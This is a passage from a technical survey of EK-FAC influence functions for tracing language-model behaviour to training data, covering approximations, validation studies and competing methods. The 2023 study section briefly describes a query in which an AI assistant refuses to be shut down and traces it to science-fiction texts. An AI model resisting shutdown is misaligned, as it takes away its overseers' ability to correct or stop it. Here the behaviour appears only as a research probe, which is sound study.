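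Memory is the main drawback. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the eigenvectors and Λ take up

M/P + P/M + 1

times as much space as the weights. This comes to 3 for a square layer and 5.25 when P = 4M, the usual shape in a transformer's MLP. For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues therefore split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and discarded the entries linking the blocks, which halved the storage for the two factors. On an 810-million-parameter model, the same shortcut changed the influence scores only slightly.

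### Searching the training data

Once the IHVP can be computed efficiently, most of the computation goes into the training gradients. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Saving the gradients to disk does not help, since loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

Grosse and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a standard method from information retrieval that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those. However, this filter removes sequences related to the query in meaning but not in wording, which are often the most interesting ones.

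The second remedy, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries. The IHVPs for all these queries then have to fit in memory, and each is as large as the set of weights under study. Before the inverse is applied, a query's gradient matrix has a rank no higher than its number of tokens, so it compresses well. Dividing by Λ + λ removes this limit on the rank, but Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 approximations still caused negligible error in the final scores. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs, a rank-32 approximation takes 1.6 million numbers instead of 400 million. This compression let them hold hundreds of queries in memory.

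To decide how much of the corpus to search, they used the distribution of scores to estimate how many unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the TF-IDF filter found. For most queries, the estimate was about five million. They scanned at least ten million, but that was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores than any they reported.

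Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, each score is a sum of contributions from the layers. The score can also be split by token, but each token's contribution depends partly on the tokens before and after it, because they affect its gradient. The token with the largest contribution therefore may not be the one whose removal would have the largest effect.

### The proximal Bregman response function

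To check such scores, one needs to know what they are supposed to predict. Since large networks rarely settle at a unique optimum, Bae, Ng and others proposed a target in 2022 that does not need one, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε ℓ(z_m, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to their old values, the middle term fits the extra example z_m, and the last term keeps the weights close to their trained values. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, meaning the loss at the new outputs minus a straight-line prediction of that loss from the old outputs. For the squared error ½(u − y)², it is ½(u − uˢ)², where uˢ is the old output, so it does not depend on the true label y.

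When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this objective whether or not training had converged. The slope of Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is also zero there, which removes the residual term R from the Hessian. The curvature of the objective at θˢ is therefore exactly G + λI, and the parameters move at the rate

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θˢ)

So if the PBRF is the target, using G in place of H introduces no error, and λ is part of the target's definition. The remaining approximations are the first-order step in ε and EK-FAC's estimate of G.

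Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF on two regression datasets and on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks small enough that they could solve the objective accurately. For each of ten test examples, they correlated the predicted and actual effects of 500 random training points. They ran a similar test on an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, approximating the PBRF with many steps of Adam. In every case, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. Over ten measurements, EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA, even counting the time to fit it.

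The language model's top results also favor EK-FAC over the dot product. Grosse and colleagues used each method to rank 100,000 training sequences for the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". Of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, 36 contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 of the dot product's. Shared words are only a rough sign of influence, but the dot product's top-ranked sequence was about damaged cars, which seems unrelated to the query.

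Agreement with the PBRF shows that EK-FAC solves its equation well, but not that the PBRF predicts what would happen if the model were trained on different data. Because the PBRF stays near the final weights, Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss changes that build up over training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They did not test how much this matters. The validation also measured correlation over 500 random training points, whereas a search returns the few highest scores among millions. A good correlation is weaker evidence about those extremes than about typical points.

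### What the 2023 study found

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Influence was concentrated, but not in single texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, and the researchers found no clear case of copying except for famous passages. In the larger models, the most influential texts had a more abstract connection to the query. When the query was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down, the smallest model's top sequences merely shared phrases such as "continue existing", while the largest model's included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query as models grew.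 The middle layers accounted for the most abstract connections. Word order had a large effect. A sentence that put the description "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" before the name "Zorald Pfaff" strongly influenced a query in the same order, but reversing the sentence removed most of the influence. Grosse and colleagues took the role-playing results as support for the view that the models were imitating rather than planning, though they noted that planning learned from very many examples might leave no single influential text. All the results concern pretrained models, not the fine-tuned assistant that wrote many of the completions.

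*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) traces reasoning to procedural knowledge in the pretraining data.

### SOURCE: following the course of training

Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they cannot account for when the model saw an example, but unrolled differentiation can. Extra weight on an example at one training step shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate. Following the shift exactly requires the parameters from every step, and by 2024 the largest model anyone had done this for had 300,000 parameters.

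Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced an approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, a shift along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ shrinks by a factor of about exp(−ηKσ). The example's own updates during the segment add up to its average gradient along that eigenvector times

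(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ

up to a factor of 1/N and a sign. EK-FAC suits this method because it supplies the eigenvalues explicitly. In place of dividing by Λ + λ, one applies these two functions to the entries of Λ.

The second function also provides an interpretation of damping. It is close to 1/σ for steep directions and to ηK for flat ones, as is the damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ would be 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the exact function is 6.3 and the damped inverse is 5, and the two are closer when σ is much larger or much smaller. An ordinary influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and λ reflects how far training had time to move along flat directions.

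Bae and colleagues used six saved checkpoints split into three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. They scored methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes after retraining on random subsets of the data. SOURCE did best on every task with a single trained model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when they averaged scores over ten models.

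SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions lack a sound basis. In networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, a method that uses gradients from several checkpoints and no curvature, while SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well at attributing a model's behaviour to the first of two training stages. The largest model in these tests was a GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

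### Fine-tuned models and diffusion models

Most deployed language models go through fine-tuning, which Grosse and colleagues left out. Bao and colleagues handle it with two inverses. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters near their pretrained values, as if it included a penalty on the distance between them. A pretraining example then shifts the pretrained parameters, and that shift carries over to the fine-tuned ones. Up to a constant, the score is

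∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (G_ft + λ_ft I)⁻¹ (G_pt + λ_pt I)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt)

where "pt" and "ft" stand for pretraining and fine-tuning. EK-FAC has to be fitted to both models. In the two pairs of models they checked, fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original norm, which makes the assumption of closeness plausible.

The method was tested on a 560-million-parameter model by asking factual questions and checking whether sentences stating the fact ranked near the top. With damping (λ) of 10⁻⁶ or less, the two-stage score beat the single-stage score and the other baselines. At 10⁻⁴, its advantage over a plain dot product nearly disappeared, as expected when λ is much larger than the eigenvalues. Even the best method fell far short of perfect retrieval.

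A case study on a three-billion-parameter model shows how hard such results are to interpret. The model wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it stated that they are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from Kyoto. Bao and colleagues treat the article's relevance as evidence in favour of the method. But they had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar to the query, so a relevant article was likely to rank first anyway.

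In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues had to work out what G should be for image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a corrupted image, so they sampled artificial noise targets around the model's own prediction and computed pseudo-gradients from them. Earlier attribution methods for these models had in effect used the empirical Fisher. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues notably improved the results. Low-rank compression of the gradients, which had worked for language models, did much worse here than storing each number at lower precision.

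In every setting, their method had a higher LDS than TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections. It was also less sensitive to the choice of damping. Retraining without the images it ranked highest raised the loss on the generated image more than retraining without those chosen by the other methods.

Its numerical predictions were less reliable. It often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but removing them mostly raised it. With enough training data, the probability of generating a given image hardly changed, whichever half of the data Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed. They conclude that the method is useful for exploring a model and curating data, but needs more work before it can be used to settle questions such as copyright infringement.

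### Software

Two packages, curvlinops and Kronfluence, have made EK-FAC easier to use. Curvlinops is a general library for curvature matrices, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended and used for their experiments. Kronfluence is dedicated to influence functions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies the effects of intervening on influential training examples, uses Kronfluence to fit a separate EK-FAC block for each MLP layer and leaves the other settings at their defaults.

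## How accurate EK-FAC is, and what reduces its errors

Getting from the Hessian H to K-FAC takes four approximations, and EK-FAC avoids only the last one.

| Step | What it discards | When little is lost |
|---|---|---|
| H to G | The residual R, from the curvature of the network's outputs | The predictions are close to the targets |
| G to separate layer blocks | Curvature linking different layers | Different layers change the outputs in unrelated ways |
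| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | Off-diagonal entries in the Kronecker eigenbasis | The true eigenvectors lie close to the Kronecker axes |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | The measured second moments | The second moments are close to products of the factors' eigenvalues |

Estimating the matrices from data also adds some noise. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that practitioners usually sample only one label per training input when they compute pseudo-gradients. Drawing more samples would reduce this noise but leave the errors in the table unchanged.

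### When the axes are wrong

EK-FAC measures curvature along the Kronecker axes, and its estimate can be far off if the true eigenvectors point elsewhere. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two equally likely data points. The first has input a = (2, 1) and output gradient g = (3, 1). The second has a = (2, −1) and g = (3, −1). The gradients a ⊗ g are (6, 2, 3, 1) and (6, −2, −3, 1), so the rows of the true block are

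(36, 0, 0, 6), (0, 4, 6, 0), (0, 6, 9, 0) and (6, 0, 0, 1)

Here A = diag(4, 1) and S = diag(9, 1), so K-FAC's estimate is diag(36, 4, 9, 1). The measured second moments are the same four numbers, so the eigenvalue correction changes nothing and both methods miss the off-diagonal 6s. The second input and the second output gradient always have the same sign, but squaring them removes the signs.

The gradient has no component along (0, 3, −2, 0) at either data point, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. With λ = 0.1 and the direction normalised to length one, the true damped inverse along it is 10. EK-FAC's is about 0.2, roughly fifty times too small. Along (0, 2, 3, 0), EK-FAC's inverse is twice the true value. More damping hides part of the error. The rule that Grosse and colleagues used for language models would set λ to 1.25 here, making the true inverse along the first direction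 0.8 and EK-FAC's 0.16.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound on EK-FAC's error that leaves this problem out. They give G and its approximation the same eigenvectors, so that only the eigenvalues differ. The error in the IHVP for a vector v is then at most

‖(Λ_true + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ + λI)⁻¹‖ · ‖v‖

But if EK-FAC had the true eigenvectors, the second moments along them would be the true eigenvalues, and the only error would be sampling noise. Without the true eigenvectors, the error can exceed the bound. In the example above, matching the eigenvalues in order of size gives a bound of 9.76 for a vector of length one, but the actual error along (0, 3, −2, 0) is 9.80.

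Zhu and Cangelosi also conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, because EK-FAC needs no iterative refinement. Their experiments don't compare the two, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the reason they give. Each step of refinement reduces LiSSA's truncation error, whereas more computation doesn't reduce EK-FAC's error.

### How much the errors affect influence scores

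Most of the evidence on this question uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it for a query q, one draws random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, usually half of it each, and retrains the model on every subset with several random seeds. The actual outcome for a subset is the average of the measured behaviour f over the seeds ξ. The predicted outcome is the sum of the influence scores τ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

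LDS(q) = ρ( {E_ξ[f(θ(Sⱼ; ξ))]}, {Σ_{z∈Sⱼ} τ(z, q)} ), for j = 1, …, M

Researchers then average this score over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its order is no better than chance. The sizes of the predicted effects don't affect the score. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work by Koh and others on removing groups of examples, in which the rank correlations were high but the absolute errors could be large.

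Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test each approximation in turn. They trained small fully connected networks on the Digits dataset, which has 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the training length, depth and width. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 100 subsets of the training data and 50 seeds. They also measured how closely each approximate inverse undid multiplication by H.

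Better approximations generally gave better scores. H scored best or about the same as G, followed in order by the exact layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The next table shows how much each step from H to K-FAC contributed to the total error and to the total drop in LDS in eight-layer networks.

| Step | 10 epochs: error / LDS loss | 100 epochs: error / LDS loss | 1,000 epochs: error / LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
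| H to G | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| G to layer blocks | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC accounted for 41 to 65% of the error across the tests of training length and depth. This was usually the largest share, but at 1,000 epochs replacing exact blocks with EK-FAC added more error.

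An approximation's share of the error is a poor guide to how much it lowers the LDS. After 10 epochs, the switch from H to G made up 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers lowered the LDS far more than using the wrong axes did, although it added much less error. The methods' scores were close together by then, so the total drop was small. Every method did worse in deeper networks, where more of the curvature linked different layers and the Kronecker axes matched the true eigenvectors less well.

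These results favour EK-FAC over K-FAC, but it is unclear how far they apply to language models. Hong and colleagues tested no transformers or convolutional networks. Instead of damping, they also used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction whose eigenvalue is below 10⁻⁴ in absolute value and inverts the rest exactly. Damping reduces the influence of directions with small eigenvalues gradually, without a cutoff, so it could change how much each approximation matters.

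### ASTRA: EK-FAC inside an iterative solver

EK-FAC is fast but biased, and LiSSA approaches the right answer slowly. Wang and colleagues combined them in an algorithm called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, meaning an approximate inverse that speeds up an iterative solver. For a query gradient v, ASTRA repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α(P + λ̃I)⁻¹[(G̃ₖ + λI)xₖ − v]

P is EK-FAC's approximation of G, λ̃ is its damping, α is the step size, and G̃ₖ is an estimate of G from a small batch. The bracketed expression is the amount by which xₖ fails to satisfy (G + λI)x = v.

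Starting from x₀ = 0, with α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, the bracket equals −v, so the first step gives (P + λI)⁻¹v, the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct this answer, and x stops changing only when it solves the equation for G itself. Errors in P therefore affect how quickly ASTRA converges but not what it converges to. Since G includes the links between layers, ASTRA also removes the block-diagonal error, but not the error from using G in place of H.

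In the example with the wrong axes, 200 steps with α = 1 would leave about 3% of the error along (0, 3, −2, 0), ignoring batch noise. LiSSA's iteration without the preconditioner would leave 58%, even at its largest safe step size.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on fully connected networks for regression and image classification, on the convolutional network ResNet-9, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained between 1,000 and 10,000 models per setting to compute the LDS, and gave EK-FAC and ASTRA the same damping. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, reaching around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the influence scores over models trained with different seeds often raised its LDS to 0.6. ASTRA gained more from averaging than EK-FAC did, perhaps because the randomness of a single training run had obscured part of the improvement.

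The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum over positions. K-FAC keeps the Kronecker form by assuming that the output gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Measuring Λ on the summed gradients can correct the eigenvalues, as it does for tokens in a language model, but the axes still depend on these assumptions.

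ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. A step size of 0.01 worked best on all four datasets in the speed test, while the best value for the plain iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1. For one query, the extra computation is small compared with scanning the whole training set. It matters more when hundreds of queries share a scan, because each query needs its own run of the solver.

### Why flat directions matter

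Stopping an iterative solver early has a side effect that is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues show that J steps of the plain iteration with step size α give approximately

(G + (λ + 1/(αJ))I)⁻¹v

The solver therefore behaves as if the damping were larger by 1/(αJ). In their FashionMNIST test, the damping λ was 0.0052 and the best step size α for the plain iteration was 0.1. Stopping after J = 200 steps would add 0.05, about ten times the intended damping. The extra damping hardly affects steep directions but greatly shrinks the answer in flat ones.

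One experiment tested whether the flat directions mattered. It used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to split the IHVP by curvature, then computed influence scores using only the directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, above 0.01, and so on down to 10⁻⁵. On both MNIST and FashionMNIST, keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS also kept rising after the steep directions had converged, as the solver made progress in the flatter ones.

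An analysis by Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, helps explain this. If Λ describes the training gradients well, each direction contributes on average

Λᵢᵢ/(Λᵢᵢ + λ)

to the score of a training example with itself. Wang and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁴ in this experiment, which gives a direction with curvature 0.1 a weight of 0.999 and one with curvature 0.001 a weight of 0.91. Flat directions are normally far more numerous than steep ones, so together they can dominate. Their weight falls away only when the curvature drops below λ.

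This makes the small entries of Λ important, and they are the ones that optimality in Frobenius norm does least to protect.

### The dispute over influence functions themselves

A more accurate inverse helps little if the influence formula doesn't predict what happens when the training data change. Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in 2020 that it often doesn't for deep networks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of that work, influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining (removing one example and training again) and were sensitive to depth, regularisation and the choice of query. Epifano and others later attributed part of the effect to how the tests were designed.

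Bae, Ng and others replied in 2022 that the tests compared influence functions with the wrong target, because retraining from scratch can end at parameters far from the original ones. They showed that the estimates were closer to the PBRF than to the results of retraining. This explains the disagreement, but it still matters to anyone who wants to know what retraining would do.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defends leave-one-out predictions more directly. Training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model, and removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of models very little. If the removal shifted the average loss by a hundredth of the loss's standard deviation between seeds, detecting the shift reliably would take hundreds of thousands of training runs. A low correlation between the predictions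 and the results from a few retrained models may therefore reflect noise in the test. The LDS reduces this noise by removing many examples at once and averaging over seeds.

They also derived influence functions without assuming the loss is convex. They proved that, as training continues, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a component in directions of zero curvature. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably, that training settles into a local minimum quickly enough, and that the example's gradient has no component in the zero-curvature directions. In a small regression network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The theorem concerns the exact Hessian of a converged model, so it offers less support for EK-FAC scores on a language model whose training stopped well before convergence.

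The linear datamodeling scores (LDS) reported by Wang and colleagues are evidence against a general failure of influence functions. A score of 0.5 is far from perfect, but it does show predictive power. Part of the earlier poor performance came from inaccurate inverse-Hessian-vector products (IHVPs).

Even with a perfect inverse, adding up individual scores ignores interactions between examples. If a dataset contains two near-identical texts, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a lot. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested this by removing groups of similar examples, using EK-FAC for the curvature. The correlation between the summed scores and the results of actual retraining was strong on MNIST but close to zero in the harder settings. Adding a term for each pair of examples raised the correlation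 by up to 0.67. The random subsets in an ordinary LDS test rarely concentrate on similar examples, so a good LDS is little evidence that the scores can predict the effect of removing, for example, every text on one topic.

### Rival methods on language models

Projection methods compress each training gradient to a short list of numbers and store it. EK-FAC in its usual form has to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries (*LoRIF*, 2026). Without compression, a single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at half precision. However, compression may discard directions that a later query needs.

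Heo, Rosser and Kim use EK-FAC to choose which parts of each gradient to store. They project the gradient onto the Kronecker axes with the largest weights, use the training gradients to find better axes within that smaller space, and store only the sign of each coordinate plus a scale for each layer. On GPT-2, this predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested, with a sixteenth of the storage per example. The new axes improve the compression, but the inverse still comes from EK-FAC and keeps its errors. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores instead of retraining. Those results show that the compression loses little, but not how accurate EK-FAC is at that scale.

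Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested more directly what influence scores find. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the texts containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those texts. They then checked whether three methods ranked those texts highly: a gradient comparison with no curvature, a projection method called TrackStar, and K-FAC. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

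Sindlinger and colleagues left EK-FAC out because, in their experience, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution. This is the main evidence against the correction. It conflicts with the results on small networks, but the settings differ. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and rescaled them to equal length, and either step could reduce the benefit of more accurate eigenvalues. They also tested whether the methods could find particular texts, which is a different task from predicting the outcome of retraining.

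Full EK-FAC also has trouble finding documents that support a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which such documents appeared among EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Some of those misses may not be errors, because a document can make an answer more likely without stating it.

*Bayesian influence functions* avoid the curvature matrix altogether. As *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes, one adds noise to further training steps so that the weights wander around their trained values, and records how the query's loss and each training example's loss vary together. If the weights follow a Gaussian whose covariance is proportional to (H + λI)⁻¹, the covariance of the two losses is, to first order, proportional to

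∇fᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ

This is the usual influence formula up to a constant. The method needs no Kronecker axes or separate layer blocks, so it avoids the errors they cause. It has sampling error instead, and reducing that error takes more samples, each of which requires evaluating the loss on every training example under study.
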